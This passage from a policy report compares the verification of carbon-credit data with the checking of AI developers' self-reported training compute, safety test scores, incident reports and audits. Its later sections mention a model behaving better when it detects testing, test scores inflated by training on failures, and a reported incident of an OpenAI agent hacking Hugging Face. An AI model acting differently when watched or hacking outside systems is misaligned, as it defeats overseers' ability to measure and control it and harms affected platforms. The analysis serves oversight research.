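Verra approved its first credits from a similar pilot in February 2026, for a solar farm in the Comoros. It holds back 20% of the credits until a full check after a year. If either registry's later check finds an error smaller than the share held back, the registry can correct it without cancelling any credits. But if the baseline is inflated, a later check that uses the same baseline will not detect the problem.

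Verra's July presentation, *Advancing Digital Solutions, Durability, & Jurisdictional REDD* (2026), reports a digital review cycle of 63 days, compared with 163 for a traditional one. Some of the difference may come from the choice of projects, since a solar farm already has a meter and a fairly simple formula. Verra has converted 24 of its crediting methods into software and is running pilots with five methods, including one for stoves and one for electric-vehicle charging.

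Figures on cost are weaker. PowerUP, which supplies pressure cookers in Uganda, expects its system to cut costs by 50 to 70% and verification time by 70%. These estimates come from the system description in Gold Standard's decision, not from measured results. The system isn't fully automatic, because field agents visit the cookers and collect the readings with a phone app.

The World Bank's *Technical Guidance Note on Standardizing Digital MRV in Carbon Markets* (2025) offers criteria for evaluating such systems. SustainCERT, which verified the Comoros project, says it chaired the group that developed the note (SustainCERT, 2025). SustainCERT brought practical experience to the group, but it also sells digital verification, which the criteria are used to judge.

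*Digital MRV and Carbon Credit Integrity* (2026) reports a survey of 137 developers, technology firms, researchers and others by the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM), which sets quality standards for credits. In the survey, 74% of respondents found the division of responsibilities unclear or not very clear, especially when a model or its data are wrong. Some also wanted safeguards against registries or software firms that both do the calculations and set the rules. Only 15% named earlier detection of fraud or other risks as a benefit of digital MRV, compared with 72% who named transparency.

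### What a signature proves

ATEC's newest stoves, introduced in February 2025, sign the data they send, according to Gold Standard's *Decision Summary* (2025) for the first quarter. In a typical system, a chip holds a secret number called a private key and uses it to compute a signature for each reading. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If an employee later changes a reading from 1.8 to 2.8 kilowatt-hours, the signature will no longer match the reading.

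A blockchain protects the archive in a similar way. It is a ledger copied across many computers, and each new batch of entries includes a digital fingerprint of the previous batch. If someone changed an old entry, its batch would no longer match the fingerprint stored in the next one, and comparing the ledger with other copies would reveal the change.

Signed data can still be wrong or incomplete, although ATEC's chief executive, Ben Jeffreys, calls data from digital MRV "irrefutable". A valid signature shows that a reading came from a device or person holding a particular key, and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that a stove is in the kitchen listed in the database, that the meter is accurate, or that the key is still secret. If a technician miscalibrates the sensor, as happened at the Berkshire power plant, the chip signs the wrong number. A signature also doesn't reveal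 that somebody has deleted an inconvenient reading, unless the device numbers its readings.

A digital signature is as valid on an estimate as on a direct measurement, and devices sometimes report estimates. One water project in Gold Standard's pilot used machine learning to estimate bacteria and arsenic from other measurements, such as acidity and cloudiness. The developer called this approach "virtual sensors". Gold Standard approved the project but told the developer to find a clearer name and document how reliable the estimates were.

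Signed and time-stamped records would still have made several of the earlier frauds harder. C-Quest's staff allegedly altered survey results after collecting them, and signed originals would have exposed any changes. A time-stamped ledger would have prevented the Chinese laboratory that changed its sampling dates from adding a report in 2021 under a 2019 date, though the laboratory could still have tested the wrong coal.

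Metering every stove is probably a bigger improvement than signing the data. Repairing one broken stove in C-Quest's sample could add hundreds to the estimated number in use. With a meter in each stove, a repair adds only the cooking done on that stove. To invent use on a large scale, a developer would have to fake thousands of separate histories, with plausible mealtimes and power cuts.

Outsiders could also repeat the calculation if developers published their data, assumptions and formula as well as the final number of credits. Gill-Wiehl and colleagues had to drop stove projects whose credits they couldn't reproduce from the paperwork. With a complete public record, a critic could change the assumed efficiency of the old cooking fire from 10% to 20% and see the effect on the number of credits within minutes.

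### Three chargers in Oregon

Oregon's Clean Fuels Program requires fuel importers to reduce the carbon intensity of their petrol and diesel, and lets them buy credits from companies that charge electric vehicles. In December 2021 the state's Department of Environmental Quality approved three chargers belonging to Merlin Thompson's company, Thompson Technical Services. In June 2022 the company reported that the chargers had supplied 14.9 million kilowatt-hours in the first quarter of that year.

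REDD-Monitor's *Merlin Thompson jailed for two years for selling fake carbon credits* reports that a fuel company, Elbow River Marketing, then paid almost $1.8 million for 16,000 credits and agreed to buy 36,000 more. Thompson did not pay the broker who had arranged the first sale, and in August the broker warned the department. An employee drove to the site, behind a convenience store in the town of Sheridan, and found the chargers wrapped in plastic and apparently not connected to power. The manufacturer had delivered them only in April, after the quarter the credits covered.

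Simple arithmetic would have shown that the claim was false. A quarter has about 2,160 hours, so each charger would have had to deliver 2,300 kilowatts day and night, enough to charge more than 900 cars a day at 60 kilowatt-hours per car. For the second quarter, the company claimed about twice as much electricity from only two chargers.

The company also named the wrong electricity supplier. The utility that serves Sheridan has much higher emissions, so even if the chargers had delivered all that power, they would have earned only about 9,100 credits. A signed meter reading would not have corrected this error, because the supplier's emission factor is a separate input.

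KTVZ's *Oregon DEQ fines coast electric charging firm record $2.7 million*, which relays the department's announcement, reports 16,089 illegitimate credits and a penalty of $2,723,895, the largest the department had ever imposed. Thompson pleaded guilty to racketeering, theft and tax evasion, and in August 2025 a judge sentenced him to two years in prison. He must also repay the full amount, which would take about 3,000 years at the required $50 a month.

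The programme had "largely run on autopilot" since 2016, with occasional checks by officials, according to Philomath News' *DEQ steps up oversight after discovery of reckless reporting by company*. The department now limits the credits a charger can earn in a quarter and examines new participants more closely. When it reviewed other companies' reports, it found errors but no similar fraud.

In the Oregon case, a company reported figures without supporting evidence, so the case doesn't show that digital signatures failed. Requiring signed readings would have made the fraud harder, because chargers in plastic wrap produce no readings. But Thompson owned the chargers, and if the department had let him register their keys without visiting the site, he might have been able to sign invented readings with a key of his own. Somebody has to check that each key belongs to a working charger at the stated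 address.

### Tokens made from retired credits

In October 2021 the Toucan project began turning carbon credits into blockchain tokens. The owner of a Verra credit retired it on Verra's registry, which prevented the owner from also selling the credit, and received a tradable token. By May 2022 Toucan had converted credits for 21 million tonnes, an estimated 2.25% of all credits, according to Ledger Insights. KlimaDAO, an online organisation, was a major buyer and used the tokens to back its own currency.

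The blockchain reliably recorded who owned each token, but this did not show whether the underlying tonne was real. Critics complained that many of the credits were old and weak. The design encouraged this, because traders could pool tokens from different projects and treat them as interchangeable. If a pooled token sells for $5, a trader who owns one credit worth $1 elsewhere and another worth $8 will convert the $1 credit and keep the other. This is the same adverse selection as in California's forest programme.

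Verra warned in November 2021 that firms making such tokens did so at their own risk. On 25 May 2022 Verra (2022) banned tokens based on retired credits, reasoning that retirement means somebody has used up the credit's environmental benefit. People had still been trading these credits on the blockchain after Verra's registry showed them as used. The ban addressed this contradiction but not the quality of the credits, which Verra itself had issued.

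Verra proposed to "immobilize" live credits instead, keeping them locked on the registry while a token circulated. JD Supra's *Verra Announces Public Consultation* (2022) reports that Verra asked for comments on the proposal between August and October. Toucan's *Response to Verra’s May 25th Announcement* welcomed the plan, while KlimaDAO criticised what it called a "closed door" approach, according to S&P Global (2022).

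In ATEC's project, Gold Standard avoids having two tradeable versions of the same credit. The credits are on Gold Standard's registry, and the copies on Hedera can only be inspected, not traded.

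## Self-reported AI computing power and safety results

AI developers also report figures about themselves that outsiders struggle to check. They estimate the computing power used to train a model, which determines whether some laws apply to it, and publish the results of their own safety tests. The comparison with carbon markets is inferred from the earlier cases and does not appear in the AI laws.

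### What developers report and who checks it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must notify the European Commission's AI Office within two weeks of reaching this threshold, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The developer must also report serious incidents.

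The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, have it recalled, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Its evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

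California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and applies its main duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. With each new model, they publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe the role of any outside evaluators. PolicyRisk adds that they normally send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) noted that the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures. The Attorney General can seek penalties from a developer that fails to disclose, but the law sets no minimum score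 for models.

New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law of July 2026 also cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think tank report. Illinois goes further by requiring an independent audit every year.

At the federal level, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December they agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

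### One assumption and a legal threshold

The European Commission (2025) published guidelines that let developers estimate training compute from their hardware:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieves. It is always below 100% because chips spend part of the time waiting for data or for one another. Language model training typically achieves between 20% and 60%.

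Suppose a developer trains a model on 5,000 chips for 60 days, and each chip has a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Sixty days is 5.18 million seconds, so at full speed the chips would perform 2.59 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The actual number depends on utilisation:

| Average utilisation | Training compute (operations) | Above the EU threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.52 × 10<sup>25</sup> | No |
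| 35% | 0.91 × 10<sup>25</sup> | No |
| 40% | 1.04 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes |
| 60% | 1.56 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes |

The developer can count the chips and the days exactly, but whether the law presumes systemic risk depends on whether utilisation is 38% or 39%. An error of this size would change a power station's allowance bill by a few per cent, but for the developer it determines whether a whole set of duties applies.

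Under the guidelines, developers use their best judgement, and their estimate may be wrong by up to 30% of the reported figure. A developer who reports 0.91 × 10<sup>25</sup> may therefore have used up to 1.18 × 10<sup>25</sup>. This tolerance is much wider than the 10% American regulators allow when testing a smokestack monitor, but it is reasonable for a developer who has to estimate the total before training ends. Honest estimates should be too high in some cases and too low in others. If nearly every estimate close to the threshold fell just below it, officials would have the same reason for suspicion as the researchers in Gujarat who found auditors' readings bunched just under the pollution limit.

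Developers also have to document their assumptions, so an official can ask how they measured utilisation. The guidelines set no default for developers without records, but an official could assume 60%, much as China assumed a high carbon content for untested coal.

The total also depends on what counts as training. If a developer generates 100 samples of private training data and keeps the best ten, the guidelines count the computing used for all 100. They exclude safety tests and experiments whose results only informed staff. A developer that uses 0.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for training and 0.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> to generate private data therefore reports 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>. If it had used the 0.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> for safety tests instead, it would report 0.9 × 10<sup>25</sup>, although its chips would have done the same amount of work. The exclusion is sensible because counting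 safety tests would discourage them, but it means an outside measurement of all the work would not match a correct report.

Reporting errors matter little for the largest models. A model trained with 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations is 50 times over the EU's threshold, and a 30% error leaves it far above the line. The more serious problem, which accurate reporting would not correct, is that the threshold is a proxy for danger. An emission factor converts tonnes of coal into tonnes of CO2, but no stable factor converts operations into danger, because better training methods get more ability out of the same computing power. If the operations needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 10<sup>25</sup> in 2023 could be matched with about 0.13 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 2026, well below the threshold. In the other direction, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming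 test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the EU's threshold, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

### Checking compute from outside

For many language models, the developer can also estimate compute from the model itself:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of text the model learns from. Training a model with 170 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If its developer reported 0.91 × 10<sup>25</sup> using the hardware formula, an official could ask about the difference.

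The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, prepared for the EU, compares the two methods and discusses how to verify training runs. Among 23 models with enough published detail, the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, so the 12% gap in the example would be unremarkable. Comparing the methods could expose a report that is wrong by a factor of five, but it could not determine whether a borderline model is above or below the threshold. Developers may also regard the size of a model and its training data as trade secrets, while hardware figures are usually less sensitive.

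Records held by other companies would provide a separate check. Chip sales records show how many chips a developer owns, but not how it used them. The 5,000 chips in the example could perform 6.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a year at 40% utilisation, six times the reported training run, but the developer might have used them to answer customers' questions for the other ten months. Sales records therefore give only an upper limit on the training a developer could have done with its own chips, and they omit any chips it rents.

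An electricity bill shows that the chips were running. If each chip and its share of the cooling draws 1.4 kilowatts, the example run uses about 10 gigawatt-hours. But chips also draw a lot of power while they wait for data, so the bill might be nearly the same at 35% and 40% utilisation. Electricity use is more helpful for detecting large undeclared runs. A run 100 times the size of the example, on the same type of chip and over the same 60 days, would need about 700 megawatts, as much as a large power station unit produces.

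Hardware logs come closest to a smokestack monitor because they record what each chip did over time. But in a cluster of 100,000 chips, some piece of hardware fails about every half hour, so a regulator would probably have to accept averages. The developer also usually controls the logs. A digital signature can prove that nobody has changed a log, but not that the log covers every chip.

Cloud companies that rent out chips bill by the hour, so they want to count every chip, while a customer developing AI near a legal threshold would prefer a lower computing total. This conflict of interest provides a useful check on the developer's reporting. Carbon credit markets mostly lack a party with this opposing interest. The check isn't available when a developer trains on its own chips, as Google does, and it is weaker when the cloud company has invested in the developer.

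### Safety scores and the tests behind them

A developer might report that its model refused 98% of the dangerous requests in a test. That figure depends on the test as well as the model, unlike the number of operations in a training run, which is a definite quantity even if it is hard to measure. The developer often chooses the requests, the version of the model that receives them, and how hard the testers may try to get the model to comply.

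The last choice alone can greatly change the result. If a model complies with any given dangerous request 2% of the time, a tester who tries each request once will report a failure rate of 2%. A tester who tries each one 50 times will get at least one harmful answer to 64% of them, if the attempts are independent. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only one of them can't work out how safe the model is against a persistent user.

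C-Quest's staff allegedly repaired the broken stoves in their sample and reported the sample as typical of all the stoves. An AI developer can make a similar error without dishonesty. Suppose a test of 1,000 dangerous requests finds 50 failures. Engineers train the model on those 50, run the test again and find none. If the training fixed only those requests, the model still fails on 5% of the requests outside the test, but its reported failure rate is now zero.

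The comparison is partly unfair to the engineers, because repairing 60 stoves does nothing for the other broken ones, whereas training on 50 failures may well improve the model's answers to thousands of similar requests. But the second test can't measure any improvement on those requests, because the engineers have already seen its questions. Measuring it requires a new sample, preferably drawn by someone who doesn't work for the developer.

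Even a new sample provides little information about rare failures. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a single failure, its true failure rate could be as high as 0.3% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). At that rate, 10 million dangerous requests would produce 30,000 failures. Nobody can use such tests to measure the rate of events that kill more than 50 people, so developers test for something related, such as whether a model can answer difficult questions about dangerous chemistry. They then have to assume how those answers relate to the risk of a catastrophe, and that assumption may matter more than any error in the score.

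A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested, just as families use a new stove more while project staff are in the kitchen. This biases every result in the same direction, so a larger sample doesn't solve the problem. Repeat readings like those in Gujarat wouldn't solve it either if the second auditor used the same recognisable test. Unobtrusive sensors showed how families cooked when nobody was watching. The nearest equivalent for AI is a sample of records from ordinary use. The developer holds those records, and they contain its customers' private conversations, so an auditor would need legal access and strict confidentiality rules.

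In another respect, safety claims are easier to test than forest credits. A developer can run the same model with and without a safeguard and compare the failures, whereas nobody can observe how a Peruvian forest would have fared over the last decade without the carbon project. An outside team with access to the model could repeat the experiment without field visits or years of waiting for trees to grow.

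### Counting incidents

Safety tests are meant to predict failures, while incident reports record those that have happened. According to Brookings, SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent threat to the public.

The first big case showed how much incident reporting depends on the law's definition of an incident. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the incident. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), more cautiously calls it unclear whether this or any other incident of the past year met the law's threshold. She adds that much of what the public knows about recent incidents comes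 from voluntary disclosures by AI companies. She had reason to stress the gap because she was introducing AB 1, a bill to fix it, but a law on incident reporting clearly has a gap if it leaves such a case in doubt.

The number of reported incidents is a poor measure of safety because a company that monitors its models closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't. Chongqing's city reviewers likewise found far more problems in the coal paperwork than the district officials had. Punishing every report would give companies a reason to look less, so it makes more sense for a regulator to reserve the heaviest penalties for incidents that a company knew about and didn't report.

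### Who chooses, pays and admits the auditor

Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor, the arrangement that produced lenient reports in Gujarat. An AI developer's auditor may face even more pressure to be lenient. A Gujarati audit firm that lost one plant as a client could find another among hundreds, but only six companies have signed the accord, so an auditor that specialises in them can't easily replace one. The voluntary commitments still have some value, because an outside auditor may notice things that an internal team missed or preferred not to write down.

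California has begun to regulate AI auditors. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes two laws from September. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. According to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*, the registry doesn't have to be fully running until January 2029, two years after the accord's auditors are due to start.

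Registration can keep out firms that are plainly unqualified or have a stake in the developer, but it doesn't show that a particular audit was done well. The firms that approved Germany's suspect fuel credits were accredited. A registry would work better if the state also repeated a sample of each auditor's tests and removed firms whose results were consistently too favourable.

Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, introduced on 7 December 2026, would have the state assign evaluators to work inside developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research, rather than letting developers choose them. Developers would also have to assess the risk of catastrophe before using a model internally, as well as before releasing it. AB 1 is the closest of the new proposals to the Gujarat reform because a developer could not replace an evaluator who reported unfavorable findings.

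Assigning evaluators to developers doesn't by itself settle how they should be paid. Auditors in Gujarat often charged less than honest measurements would have cost. An AI evaluator needs expensive computing time and skills that developers pay highly for, so a low fee would buy either a shallow audit or an evaluator who hopes for a job at the company. A central fund, financed by a charge on all large developers, could pay enough without letting any of them set the fee. An evaluator who spends years inside one company may also come to share its staff's views. A limit on consecutive years at one company, like the one for Gujarat's auditors, would suit embedded evaluators, though each new one would need time to learn the systems.

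Auditors need access as much as independence. An auditor who sees only a developer's documents can check whether they agree with one another, as Chongqing's reviewers did, but not whether they are true. To test a safety result, the auditor needs the version of the model that customers or staff use, freedom to choose the questions, and the records of tests that the developer ran but did not publish. An auditor without those records could not tell whether a developer had run ten tests and reported only the best two. The EU's AI Office already has the legal power to evaluate models. Its evaluation unit has far more staff than the three officials who handled Germany's fuel credits, but its work is harder. The Commission expects outside evaluators to use inconsistent methods at first and says it may have to establish a common approach.

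The people qualified to audit AI developers are few and closely connected. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, recommends that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI systems. It describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management while government bodies verify their claims. Since finishing the report, one of its authors has joined Anthropic, another has joined the state office that receives the incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves show how hard it will be to staff an audit profession with people who have no past or future connection to the developers, though they are not evidence that the report is biased.

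AEI's report argues for a lighter approach that starts with required transparency, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Carbon markets offer some support for this. The UN's HFC-23 rules included caps that looked prudent, but plants kept earning credits under them long after the flaw was public. A detailed AI safety test written into law in 2026 could become just as outdated. But transparency lets outsiders hold a developer to its promises only if someone can check whether it kept them. The law could leave the choice of tests flexible while specifying who runs them and what information the testers may see.

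### Where the comparison breaks down

Training compute is more like the coal burned in a power station than like avoided deforestation. A good enough instrument could have counted the operations the chips performed, and the calculation doesn't require an estimate of what would otherwise have happened. The methods that worked for physical quantities, such as comparing independent records and making unannounced visits, should therefore work reasonably well for compute. Safety has neither a physical quantity to count nor an agreed unit. A regulator can add up tonnes of CO2 from a cement works and a steel mill, but can't add a refusal rate to a score in a hacking test, and two developers' refusal rates aren't comparable if the requests differed.

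There are too few large AI developers to use some of the methods that exposed over-crediting in carbon markets. Researchers found over-crediting in forest projects by averaging over dozens of them, because the estimate for any single project was unreliable. Six large developers are too few for this approach, but few enough for a regulator to know each one well. Permanent inspectors would cost far too much for a project that sells 1,000 carbon credits, but little compared with the billions a large AI developer spends on computing.

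AI safety results aren't traded, so an inflated score doesn't entitle another company to be less safe in the way that a false carbon credit lets its buyer emit a real tonne. The developer still gains by avoiding a delay or reassuring customers, but that gain has no market price. China can fine a power plant five to ten times what it gained from false data. A court would struggle to calculate such a fine for an overstated safety result, which is one reason the EU links its fines to turnover instead.

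Reporting errors also add up differently in AI than in carbon markets. If 10% of the credits in a market are false, the climate still benefits from the rest, and a regulator can cancel other credits to make up the difference. Correct safety reports on nine AI models do nothing to limit the harm from a tenth model that is dangerous but was wrongly reported as safe. Reports that are right on average would therefore be a great improvement in carbon markets but are not enough for AI.

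AI developers have better reasons for secrecy than carbon project developers do. Researchers could recalculate forest credits because the project documents and satellite images were public, but a full account of an AI model's weaknesses might help an attacker or a competitor. The California Legislature exempted critical incident reports and summaries of the risks of internal model use from the state's public records law. Developers may also redact what they publish if they explain why and keep the originals for five years. Outsiders can still test publicly available models, but not those that companies use only internally.

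This secrecy makes insiders more important. At C-Quest, new managers uncovered the false stove surveys. SB 53 protects employees of AI developers who report certain risks or breaches of the law, and AB 1 would strengthen that protection.
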